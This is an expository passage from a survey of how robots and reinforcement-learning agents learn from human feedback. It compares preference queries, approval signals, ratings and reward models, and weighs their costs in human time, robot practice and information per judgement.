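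In Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones. Many policies in that task behave almost identically, so random questions often showed two clips that were hard to tell apart. Careful selection also clearly helped in Cart-pole. It helped little in Acrobot, where a simulated gymnast swings up into a handstand, because 25 random questions were already enough. It also made little difference in a bicycle-balancing task.

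All the answers came from a program that had access to a near-optimal policy and made random errors. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. For the bicycle, Wilson and colleagues chose only starting positions close to balance, because from most others the bicycle falls under any policy. Short clips take less effort to judge, but someone has to know which moments are worth showing the trainer.

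### What happens when a program underrates its trainer?

The noise model requires an assumption about the trainer's competence, expressed as M, where a higher value means more errors. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, tested what happens when the program underestimates that competence. They repeated a grid-world experiment from *Interactive Robot Education*, in which a simulated trainer made errors according to the formula above. The trainer's true M was 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the program assumed either the true value or a higher one.

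As expected, the program learned faster from a more competent trainer. Surprisingly, a trainer of the same competence made more errors when the program assumed a higher M. A program that assumes a higher M gives each answer less weight, so it learns more slowly and keeps showing poor trajectories that are hard to rank. The trainer then makes more errors, which slow learning further. The error rate fell quickly when the trainer was competent and the program assumed the right M.

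The trainer was a formula, so this loop follows from the assumption that close comparisons cause errors. A person might also get bored or annoyed by a robot that doesn't seem to learn, which would strengthen the loop, but the experiment could not show that. Akrour and colleagues never tested a program that assumed too low an M. The results for policy labels suggest that this can be worse, because assuming 80% accuracy for everyone severely damaged learning from unreliable trainers. In their talk, Sebag and colleagues recommend a bit of care, but not too much.

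*Programming by Feedback* also reports how many judgments several tasks needed.

| Task | Judgments needed | How the program knew what its actions would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal in a 25-cell grid | 30 | Model estimated from 1,000 random moves |
| Nao robot reaches a target pose, 13 states | 10 | Model estimated from 1,000 random moves |
| Nao robot reaches a target pose, 20 states | 24 | Model estimated from 1,000 random moves |
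| Balance a pole on a cart | 2 | Model estimated from 33,000 random moves |
| Balance a bicycle | 15 | Simulator |

The number of judgments needed depends heavily on how the designer describes the behaviour. For the pole, Akrour and colleagues used nine features, one of them centred near the balanced position, so the program mainly had to learn that this feature was the important one. In the grid, the description listed the time spent in each cell but not which cells were neighbours. The program therefore couldn't apply what it learned about one cell to the cell next to it, and it needed 30 judgments.

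Akrour and colleagues compare these numbers with those from Wilson and colleagues' experiments, which took about 15 questions for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. But a trainer can make fewer judgments and still have to watch more. Twenty questions, each with two clips of 300 steps, would have meant watching 12,000 steps of cycling, while a single successful ride in *Programming by Feedback* lasted 30,000 steps.

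### Questions about driving

The trainer in the e-puck and grid tasks had one goal to convey, but a passenger in a self-driving car wants to balance speed, distance from other cars and staying in lane. She also can't easily demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or give it a numerical score. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program construct both trajectories for each comparison. The trajectories obey the car's dynamics and can include other moving cars.

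The program looks for the question that will remove the most volume from the set of possible reward functions. For the arm's three utility functions, it would also choose the fast reach over the steadier one, because only the fast reach divides them. Unlike in EUS, the choice in *volume removal* does not depend on how good either trajectory is. Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on the number of questions needed. In simulated driving, their method learned the reward faster than methods that did not actively choose questions or did not construct them. They then tested it with people.

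In a later experiment, reported in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 questions about driving, chosen by volume removal. About 70 were enough for safe and sensible driving, though the researchers judged this by looking at the results. The program prepared ten questions at a time because computing a new one after every answer is slow, but this meant it couldn't use the earlier answers in a batch to choose the later questions. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), 15 licensed drivers answered 70 actively chosen questions to train a model and another 75 to test its predictions.

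Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from comparisons very inefficient, because each answer is binary while the reward function is continuous and high-dimensional. They combine comparisons with demonstrations, even though good demonstrations are hard to get. Their criticism fits the estimate that one demonstration was worth 15 answers.

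Volume removal can also choose questions that are hard to answer. Suppose the program multiplies the weight of each reward function by the probability that it would have produced the trainer's answer. If the two trajectories are identical, that probability is one half for every function, so either answer halves all the weights. The program counts this as removing half the volume, although it has learned nothing. *Information gain* avoids the problem by measuring how much the answer is expected to reduce the program's uncertainty. For identical trajectories, the expected reduction is zero.

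*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared information gain with volume removal. Trainers gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially early on, and the program learned faster. Adding an "About Equal" option improved volume removal a great deal in simulation, but the program still learned faster with information gain. A program can therefore reduce the trainer's errors by asking easier questions, in addition to allowing for errors afterwards.

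Choosing comparisons by information gain may still require more of them than necessary. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues argue that identifying every parameter of a reward function is wasteful, because many different parameter values lead to the same behaviour. They propose learning the function only as precisely as the behaviour requires, which is also the reasoning behind APRIL's use of EUS.

A program can also ask fewer questions by waiting until it has a decision to make. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), when a simulated car is behind a slower one, the program asks whether the person would rather slow down or overtake, because the right move depends on how aggressively she likes to drive. Twenty-two people tried this method and two others, with five drives for each. It did significantly better on every measure than asking at random, but on only one measure than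 asking whenever the program was uncertain.

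## Which of these ideas worked with deep networks?

Most of the machines described so far needed a person to choose what information they would use. Akrour and colleagues defined the e-puck's 16 states by hand, and MacGlashan and colleagues designed features to detect the TurtleBot's pink ball. A deep neural network, which has several layers of adjustable weights, can learn its own features from raw images, but it usually needs far more examples than a person can provide. Knox and Stone described a Tetris board with 22 numbers, while two consecutive screens of the Atari game Bowling contain 51,200 numbers.

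Researchers tried two solutions in 2017. For comparisons, they trained one network to predict people's judgments, then used those predictions to train a second network for millions of steps. For approval, they trained most of the network on images beforehand, so the trainer's feedback only had to adjust the last few layers.

### A reward model learned from short clips

The method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe has three parts, which run at the same time:

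1. The policy acts in a simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better one, calls them equal or says that she can't tell.
3. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to score each step so that its scores agree with her answers.

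The policy doesn't wait for the person. It goes on practising with the latest reward model while she watches clips or takes a break.

Each clip lasts between one and two seconds. If r̂ is the reward model's score for a single step, then:

P(she prefers clip 1) = exp(sum of r̂ over clip 1) / [exp(sum of r̂ over clip 1) + exp(sum of r̂ over clip 2)]

Suppose the scores add up to 3 for a clip of a slow reach and 2 for a clip of a fast one. The model then predicts that the person comparing them will pick the slow reach with probability e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 73%. If the person picks the fast reach, training raises its total and lowers the other. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 103 and 102 would also give 73%.

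Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, so one careless answer about an obvious case can't rule out the right reward function, which was possible in Akrour and colleagues' noise model.

The program chooses questions by training three reward models on different samples of the answers and asking about the clips on which the models' predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation and would have preferred to measure how useful each answer would be, as APRIL does. In some tasks, their method did worse than choosing at random.

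### Simulated robots, Atari games and a backflip

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to learning from the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear progress in most games, but often below learning from the game's score |
| One-legged robot does backflips | 900, in under an hour | Flipped repeatedly and landed upright |
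| Two-legged robot moves forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned the movement |
| Car in the game Enduro stays level with traffic | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

The last three tasks had no reward function, and the method is meant for this kind of problem. For these tasks, Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback and judged the results themselves. For most of the others, they hired contractors, who typically answered a question in three to five seconds.

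Christiano and colleagues also trained policies on synthetic answers from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. In Atari, 5,500 human answers were often only about as useful as 3,300 synthetic ones, or 40% fewer. They suggest this was because the contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace. In Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

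People's answers worked better than the program's in two tasks. For Ant, a simulated walking robot, people were instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped it learn. In Enduro, a random driver rarely passes other cars, but people gave credit for catching up with them. These comparisons are rough, because each result with human answers comes from a single run.

Asking all the questions at the start also caused problems, because the reward model then learned only from early, clumsy play. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. People therefore have to keep answering questions as the policy improves, even though they see less than 1% of what it does.

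### Who can watch a thousand hours of practice?

Christiano and colleagues use that 1% to argue against earlier methods. They point out that the prosthetic arm and COACH learned only during episodes in which a trainer gave feedback. That works for a TurtleBot that needs two minutes to learn to follow a ball, but a good Atari policy takes thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone can watch. They acknowledge that TAMER also learns a model of the trainer, but say that its tasks were much simpler and quicker to learn.

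Christiano and colleagues criticise Akrour and colleagues on different grounds, because APRIL and *Programming by Feedback* already let the machine practise alone between judgments. Both programs scored behaviour with a weighted sum of hand-made features, which would not work for raw images. They also showed people whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues showed short clips, so collecting about a hundred times as many comparisons took less than ten times as much human time.

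The argument depends on practice being easy to get. Warnell and colleagues reply that the method needs about ten million steps of practice and a simulator running in the background while the person answers. A robot that acts ten times a second would need more than 11 days to take that many steps.

### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

Warnell and colleagues' alternative, Deep TAMER, still takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Most of its design changes reduce how much the network has to learn from the trainer.

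Before the trainer arrives, the program collects game screens by playing at random. One network compresses each pair of screens into 100 numbers, and another rebuilds the screens from those numbers. The program trains both networks until the 100 numbers capture most of what is on the screens. It then discards the second network and freezes the first, which has about 76,000 weights. The trainer's feedback adjusts only a small network that takes the 100 numbers as input and has roughly 2,000 weights.

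The program also uses each signal many times. It stores every signal and updates the network with a sample of old ones every ten steps, while the trainer sends a new one only about every 25 steps. A new signal triggers an update immediately, so the trainer can see its effect. To allow for her reaction time, the program treats each signal as a possible judgment of anything that happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. That window is nearly ten times as long as the one in Mountain Car and covers about 76 steps.

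Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training for ten minutes and then trained a new program for 15 minutes. On average, the programs scored more than their trainers after seven minutes, and more than a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine programs ended up playing better than their trainers. The original TAMER, tested with five trainers and the same images, learned nothing useful. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms also failed in 15 minutes. Even after days of training, such algorithms had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270.

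Bowling suits learning from approval unusually well. The game gives no points until the ball hits the pins, so a program learning from the score gets little guidance, while a person can see straight away that the ball is heading for the wrong spot. There are also few decisions to judge, since the player only picks a starting position and may then spin the ball once. Bowling was not among the seven games that Christiano and colleagues tried, so the two papers don't show which method is better at Atari. Deep TAMER also used a simulator to produce its images of random play. For a physical robot, someone would have to collect those images another way.

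### COACH in Minecraft

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, made similar changes to COACH, which treats feedback as the advantage of an action. Their Deep COACH also uses an image network that was trained on 10,000 pictures from random play and then frozen, and it reuses old feedback. It stores this feedback in stretches of up to ten steps, each ending with a signal from the trainer.

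Reusing feedback is riskier in COACH than in TAMER because the trainer was judging a policy that has since changed. The program therefore weights each old action by its current probability divided by its probability at the time. If the policy now chooses a left turn half as often as before, the old left turn counts half as much.

Deep COACH also keeps the probabilities of all the actions nearly equal and always takes the most likely one. If the probabilities are 34%, 33% and 33%, one "bad" is enough to change the action the trainer sees, whereas at 98%, 1% and 1% she might have to repeat it many times.

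Two of the researchers taught Deep COACH two tasks in the game Minecraft, which they slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. It learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room clockwise, each with fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes of training. The original COACH, given the same compressed images, failed to reach the block in some episodes and occasionally got stuck repeating one action whatever the trainer did.

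Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed. On patrol it kept stopping, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Arumugam and colleagues explain that its credit windows overlapped, so feedback on a left turn also affected a right turn made just before or after it, and the program kept switching between the two. They had tuned all the methods informally, and both trainers knew how Deep COACH worked, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the methods would perform with other people or on other tasks.

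*GUIDE* gives better evidence about ordinary trainers. Fifty people with no knowledge of the algorithm each gave continuous feedback for ten minutes in games that included a version of Bowling and a maze with hidden treasure. The success rate was up to 30% higher than with reinforcement learning alone. However, the program added the feedback to an environmental reward, so the study doesn't show that approval was enough by itself. During the session, another network learned to imitate the trainer's feedback, and it supplied feedback for ten more minutes after the trainer stopped. The policy could therefore keep learning without anyone watching, an ability Christiano and colleagues had found missing in earlier approval methods.

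### What is a comparison evidence of?

Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) think people instead judge how good the decisions were.

For example, a robot might start ten steps from a door and receive −1 for every step until it gets there. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the summed-reward formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

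Knox and colleagues use the clip's *regret* instead. When actions have predictable results, it is:

regret = best return possible at the start − (reward during the clip + best return possible at the end)

Moving towards the door leaves eight steps to go, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. Moving away leaves twelve, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The probability of a choice depends on the difference:

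P(she prefers clip 1) = 1 / [1 + exp(regret of clip 1 − regret of clip 2)]

This gives the first clip a 98% chance.

Regret adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available. This equals the negative sum of the actions' advantages under the best possible policy. Because that policy doesn't change as the learner improves, a preference between two clips should stay the same too, unlike feedback in COACH.

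The two readings also differ when luck is involved. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket contains a lot of reward, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision.

Knox and colleagues tested both readings on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people recruited online. The clips showed a delivery van on a grid, and the participants had learned what each move, coin and collision was worth in dollars. The average prediction error, or loss, was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers probabilities of roughly 54%, 57% and 50%, respectively. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did, but it left most of the variation in them unexplained.

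The regret reading had the largest advantage when there were few comparisons. With between 18 and 90 comparisons, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the other reading. With about 180 or more, both readings led to near-optimal driving.

### Adding two to every step

The summed-reward reading has another weakness, which remains even when every answer is perfect. If we add 2 to every reward in the door example, each step earns +1 instead of −1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted preferences don't change, but the best policy is now to stay away from the door forever. A program that learns from such comparisons can't tell the two reward functions apart, and if it picks the wrong one, the robot will walk in circles, as it did for the trainer who praised too generously.

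Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the ends of episodes, so the policy could not gain or lose anything by finishing early. Their actual reason for removing them was that the end of an episode gives away information about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that the problem partly explains why researchers so often use tasks of fixed length.

Regret avoids the problem because adding 2 changes which actions are best, and so changes the regret of each clip. But to calculate regret, the program needs the best possible return under every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues could approximate this on a small grid, but it is much harder with images. Their model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely in tasks they don't know well.

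*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people's answers follow regret but the program treats them as based on summed reward. The two formulas have the same form, so the program's "reward" would be an estimate of how good each action is compared with the best one. A policy could then take the action with the highest score at each step, as TAMER does. This may be one reason the summed-reward formula has worked with people. The explanation would also fit Enduro, where people gave credit for approaching a car before the driver had passed it.

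### Changing the question

People's answers also depend on the wording of the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked some participants "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", the first question moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. The second had no significant effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret.

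Training had a stronger effect. Participants who learned to calculate summed reward or regret followed that quantity much more closely in the same game. When they moved to a new game, only the training in summed reward carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think calculating regret had tired people out. Each group in these two experiments had only nine or ten people.

Christiano and colleagues probably influenced their contractors in a similar way by telling them to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the player had got into its situation, which favours the summed-reward reading. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gave a more direct cue by displaying each clip's total reward above it while five volunteers answered 400 questions about a simulated robot opening a window. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that displaying this total makes people follow it more closely,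 so the volunteers' answers may be a poor guide to how people would judge the robot unaided.

### What do physical robots learn from now?

Current robot systems usually start from demonstrations and use judgments to improve on them. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) taught a physical Franka arm to put a cube in a bowl, fold shorts, put toast on a plate and set a table. They found that it was often hard to say which of two runs was better overall. For example, the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper in one run, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another.

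Their annotators therefore watched two complete runs, named the qualities that mattered, such as speed or hygiene, and chose the better run on each quality. For the toast task, they compared 295 pairs of runs and gave about 1,477 answers, or five per pair, under 41 labels. The reward model uses the same formula as Christiano and colleagues' but takes the name of the quality as an extra input. As the robot got better at folding shorts, the annotators moved from checking whether each fold had happened to looking for wrinkles, much as a clicker trainer raises her standards.

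Torne and colleagues say that the kind of reinforcement learning that works in simulators is too slow for a physical robot, so they train the policy to reproduce recorded runs when given their scores. The user then asks it for high scores. The robot collects new runs between rounds of training. Across the four tasks, this method did 38 percentage points better than the next best one, with 20 test runs per method and task. It is less clear how much of the gain came from asking about separate qualities and how much from having more answers. In one simulated task, a program that received the same number of answers, all about overall preference, succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 84% for the new method, a difference within the margin of error.

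Physical robots also learn from signals other than comparisons. With *π*0.6* (2025), a person labels the outcome of each whole run and can take over to correct a mistake. The system is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and its first training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. A second network learns from the outcomes to predict how well a run will go. The program uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each action and trains the policy to favour actions with a high advantage. COACH takes the advantage from the trainer's feedback, whereas here the trainer only has to say how the run ended.

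*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a method that also learns from the moments when a person takes over. The paper argues against an earlier method that compared whole runs, because it required both runs to take place under the same conditions, which the paper describes as infeasible outside the laboratory.

Other researchers have replaced the human judge with Google's Gemini model. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Gemini rated the behaviour of a physical Sawyer arm that had to sweep a bowl across a line, open a drawer and pick up a banana. People only steered the arm through 50 demonstrations of each task. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) used Gemini's comparisons on the same type of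 arm. Gemini sometimes hallucinates, which can make its labels wrong, so the researchers adjusted the training to tolerate errors. People still decided whether the real arm had succeeded.

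## How much human time and robot time does each method need?

Deep TAMER learned Bowling from 15 minutes of approval, while Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game. These figures don't show which method takes less time, because the first is a length of time, the second is a number of answers, and neither includes the machine's practice. A fair comparison needs four quantities: how many judgements the trainer gives, how much information each one carries, how many minutes of attention they take, and how many steps or runs the machine needs.

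Researchers seldom report all four. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies of robots that learn from people. Eight counted the pieces of feedback, five measured mental workload, and only one looked at the timing of feedback.

### The experiments side by side

| Method and task | Trainer | Human cost | Robot cost |
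|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, Tetris | 9 people | About 15 minutes each, after practice | 10 games, with the best play by the third |
| TAMER, five behaviours on Nexi | 1 researcher | 4.7 to 27.3 minutes of active training per behaviour | The same minutes, plus pauses |
| Actor-critic, simulated prosthetic arm | 1 person | Under 10 minutes | 300,000 steps |
| COACH, five behaviours on a TurtleBot | 1 researcher | Under 2 minutes per behaviour | Up to about 3,600 steps per behaviour |
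| Actor-critic with added ratings, simulated paralysed arm | 10 people | 2,500 ratings each, in about 5 hours | 2,500 reaches, or 250,000 steps |
| Advise, small Pac-Man board | Simulated | A label for up to every move | 300 games |
| Policy shaping, Pac-Man | 26 people | 5 minutes of recorded play to label per board | 1,000 games per board |
| PPL, maze | Simulated | 39 demonstrations to rank | About 2,700 runs, or 5.4 million steps |
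| APRIL, Mountain Car and cancer treatment | Simulated | 15 comparisons per task | Not reported |
| Comparisons with a noise model, e-puck | Researchers | 5 judgements | About one attempt per judgement, with a transition model supplied |
| Improving proposed trajectories, Baxter | 5 people | 5 pieces of feedback and 5.5 minutes per task | No practice, because a planner supplied the movements |
| Reward model, Atari | Contractors | 5,500 comparisons per game, or about 5 to 8 hours | 50 million steps |
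| Deep TAMER, Bowling | 9 people | 15 minutes, or about 720 signals | About 18,000 steps, plus random play beforehand |

Some of these figures are calculated from published ones. The Atari hours are based on three to five seconds per answer, the contractors' typical time. The Bowling program took about 20 steps a second and received a signal about every 25 steps, which gives 18,000 steps and 720 signals in 15 minutes.

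A large number of steps can take very little time. Pilarski and colleagues ran the prosthetic arm for 300,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each, or 25 minutes in total. A Nexi action lasted up to 2.5 seconds, and 300,000 actions of that length would take more than eight days.

### What does it cost to save a judgement?

PPL needed only 39 demonstrations, but the robot practiced extensively between them. In each round of practice, it tried 70 policies (ten sets of seven) for 2,000 steps each, for a total of about 2,700 runs over the whole experiment. A simulator can finish these quickly, but a physical robot that acts ten times a second would need 150 hours. That is a serious drawback for a method that Akrour and colleagues designed for robots without a simulator.

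The rival program, which used the trainer's preferences directly, needed 140 demonstrations. If it showed the trainer every policy it tried, it also needed only 140 runs. PPL therefore saved about 100 judgements but added about 2,560 runs, or about 25 runs for each judgement saved. At ten steps a second, each saved judgement would spare a person about three minutes of watching but add almost an hour and a half of robot time.

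Using extra robot runs to reduce the number of questions makes sense when the person's time is scarcer than the robot's. Extra runs use very few resources in a simulator, but they wear out a physical robot, so it may be better to ask the person more often there.

We can't do the same calculation for APRIL. Akrour and colleagues counted the answers it needed from the trainer. In the cancer task, the program simulated each candidate policy 11 times to average out chance, but they don't say how many candidates it tried before each question.

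### How much can one judgement tell the machine?

Information theory measures answers in *bits*. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less if the program could already guess it.

PPL's "39 demonstrations" can describe very different amounts of work and information, depending on how a person judges the policies. If she ranked all 39 by inserting each into an ordered list by binary search, she would need at most 171 comparisons. The full ranking would be one of 39! possible orders, so it could carry up to log₂(39!), or about 154 bits. If she only said whether each new policy beat the best so far, she would give 38 answers and at most 38 bits.

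Most of those 38 answers would also be easy to guess. If the policies came in random order, the last one would have only a 1 in 39 chance of being the best, so the last answer would carry 0.17 bits on average. PPL and APRIL both try to show policies with a higher chance of being the best, and APRIL's 15 answers could carry up to 15 bits in total.

Mistakes reduce the information further. If "right" and "wrong" are equally common and each label is correct with probability C, a label carries:

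information = 1 + C log₂ C + (1 − C) log₂ (1 − C)

One label provides 0.71 bits of information when the trainer is right 95% of the time (C = 0.95), 0.28 bits when C is 0.8, and 0.007 bits when C is 0.55. A trainer who is right 55% of the time must therefore give about 38 labels to match the information in one label from a trainer who is right 80% of the time.

The same formula applies to comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 5% error rate even for obvious choices. At that rate, the 5,500 answers for each game carried at most about 3,900 bits.

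A rating scale has a higher limit, up to 2.3 bits for five stars and 3.5 bits for a scale from 0 to 10. But a program benefits from the extra bits only if people use the scale consistently and the learning algorithm can use the differences between ratings.

### Watching now or answering later

The Bowling trainers gave about 48 approval signals a minute, while someone who takes three to five seconds over each comparison gives 12 to 20 answers. But an approval trainer has to watch for as long as the machine is learning from her, whereas the contractors who made comparisons for Christiano and colleagues could take a break while the policy kept practising.

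An approval trainer can also avoid this by judging recorded behaviour. The volunteers who labelled Pac-Man's moves watched videos, and the program learned from their labels afterwards. But a trainer who judges a recording can't correct the machine's next move or see whether it has learned what she meant.

If a program chooses when to ask for feedback, it also determines which of a person's reactions it receives. Coroiu and colleagues tested this in virtual reality with a robot that moved around near people. Some participants gave feedback when the system asked, and others gave it whenever they wanted. Volunteered feedback better matched how safe people said they had felt. Scheduled questions may take less of a person's attention, but they may also miss the moment when a robot comes too close.

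### Stars or a choice between two

The fairest way to compare types of feedback is to have similar people teach the same robot the same task. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, did this with 30 people and Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper had to swing a ball on a string into a cup attached to its hand. Some participants rated each movement from one to five stars, while others watched two movements and chose the better one. Training stopped after five successful movements in a row or 80 movements in total.

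Hindemith and colleagues then repeated the experiment with cameras in place of people. The cameras measured how close the ball came to the cup, and the two learning algorithms stayed the same.

| Source and type of feedback | First hit, average movement number | Share of movements that hit |
|---|---|---|
| People, stars | 36.0 | 18% |
| People, choices | 18.9 | 30% |
| Cameras, scores | 24.1 | 25% |
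| Cameras, choices | 27.9 | 19% |

With people, choices did significantly better on both measures. With cameras, scores led to a significantly higher share of hits, but the difference in the first hit could easily be due to chance. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that choices did better with people because people are better at comparing movements than at scoring them.

That is probably part of the explanation, and the interviews support it. Several star raters said they had at first given five stars for a near miss but later only for a hit, so the same movement could earn different scores at different times. However, people also had only five stars to choose from, while the cameras gave the scoring algorithm exact distances. So the coarse scale could explain some of the difference even if people had used it perfectly.

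The number of bits doesn't predict which group did better. By the 19th movement, the people who chose between movements had given about nine answers, worth at most nine bits. By the 36th, the star raters had given about 35 ratings. Their program updated only after every tenth rating, so it had learned from 30 of them, worth up to 70 bits. But the program that used choices had already changed the movement nine times, while the one that used stars had changed it only three times.

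Choices reduced the robot's practice before its first hit but didn't save the participants any time. They spent an average of 7.2 minutes teaching with choices and 6.5 minutes with stars, a difference that was not significant. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how demanding, usable or satisfying they found the task.

Other researchers, including Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), favour ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, they argue that a comparison carries only one bit and does not show whether either behaviour was good. If both were poor, the trainer can only call them equal. They cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found ratings less effort than comparisons and had more success with them. On simulated robot tasks, Kharyal and colleagues' own method, which learns from ratings, did at least as well as existing methods that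 use comparisons or ratings. But their study with people compared it with another rating method, so it does not show whether people are better at giving ratings or comparisons.

### Two buttons or a scale from 0 to 10

Approval also raises the question of how finely a trainer should grade. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, recruited 90 people online to judge a robot arm that had to press a green button. Half could answer only "good" or "bad", and the other half gave a number from 0 to 10. Everyone judged 200 three-second clips. The researchers did not tell them that the second hundred clips repeated the first.

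Both groups took about half an hour (29 minutes 22 seconds with two buttons and 29 minutes 56 seconds with the scale). The clips totaled ten minutes, so each three-second action took about nine seconds of a person's time, including the instructions. The prosthetic arm, by contrast, needed less than ten minutes of attention for 25 minutes of signal.

People who used two buttons gave a clip the same judgement both times in 76.3% of cases. With the scale, they repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within two points of it 77.7% of the time. That margin is generous, since it can cover five of the eleven possible answers. Still, the scale ratings were more consistent than chance, because two random ratings would be that close only about 40% of the time, while two random button presses would match 50% of the time.

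The repeated clips also show roughly how much information a button press carries. If each press matches a person's settled opinion with probability C, two presses agree with probability C² + (1 − C)². Agreement of 76.3% then gives a C of about 0.86, which corresponds to 0.42 bits per press. C measures only how consistent she is with herself, so she could still be consistently wrong about what the robot should do.

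Yu and colleagues then trained a separate TAMER program on each person's feedback and tested it on the robot, using a programmed score that could range from −50 to 14. Programs trained on the raw numbers scored about 0.9 points lower on average than those trained on button presses. After the researchers passed the numbers through a filter called STEADY, programs trained on them scored 4.22 points higher than those trained on button presses. STEADY sorts each person's numbers into a high group and a low group and gives more weight to clear cases, so a 6 can count as praise from a harsh judge and criticism from a generous one.

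The finer scale therefore took people almost no extra time, but it was useful only with an algorithm that adjusted for how each person used the scale. The evidence comes from one simple task, in which the robot could move in only five directions.

### Comparisons against other ways of teaching

In *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025) tested what happens when people can do more than choose between movements. Thirty-three people who had never used a Kinova robot arm were asked to teach one to play minigolf. All of them judged 40 pairs of movements, and they could prefer one, both or neither. Allowing "both" and "neither" answers Kharyal and colleagues' objection to comparisons. Fifteen people could only compare movements. The other 18 could also mark a movement as one to follow or avoid, change the arm's speed, control how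 much it experimented, return to a saved movement, or guide the arm by hand.

The arm hit the hole a median of 26.5 times in 80 movements with the extra controls and 5 times without them. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.68, which means that if we pick one person from each group at random, the chance that the one with the extra controls got more hits is 68 percentage points higher than the chance that the other did. People with the extra controls were also more satisfied, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.3. Their first hit came after 18 movements on average instead of 35, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

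Both groups judged the same number of pairs, but the second group gave the program much more information. A person who saves a good movement and returns to it can undo a bad stretch of learning in two clicks. Only two people used the option to guide the arm by hand, so demonstrations account for little of the second group's advantage.

Comparisons are exhausting for some people. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) worked with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a mobile robot helping to prepare a meal and expressed their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them.

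| How people expressed their preferences | Average time | Amount of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 minutes 10 seconds | All questions answered |
| Speech or text in their own words | 6 minutes 16 seconds | 73 words on average |
| Pairwise comparisons | Stopped at 30 minutes | About 41 of 153 comparisons |

Each comparison took about 44 seconds, roughly ten times as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed. At that rate, all 153 comparisons would have taken almost two hours. Participants also reported a much lower workload when they used their own words.

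The test put comparisons at a disadvantage because it included every pair. A program that chose which pairs to ask about could have asked fewer questions, though Shankar and colleagues think even this would be too many for people with severe impairments. Free speech was quick partly because a large language model did much of the interpretation, turning remarks into rules for the robot with the help of a framework from occupational therapy and what it had learned from other text.

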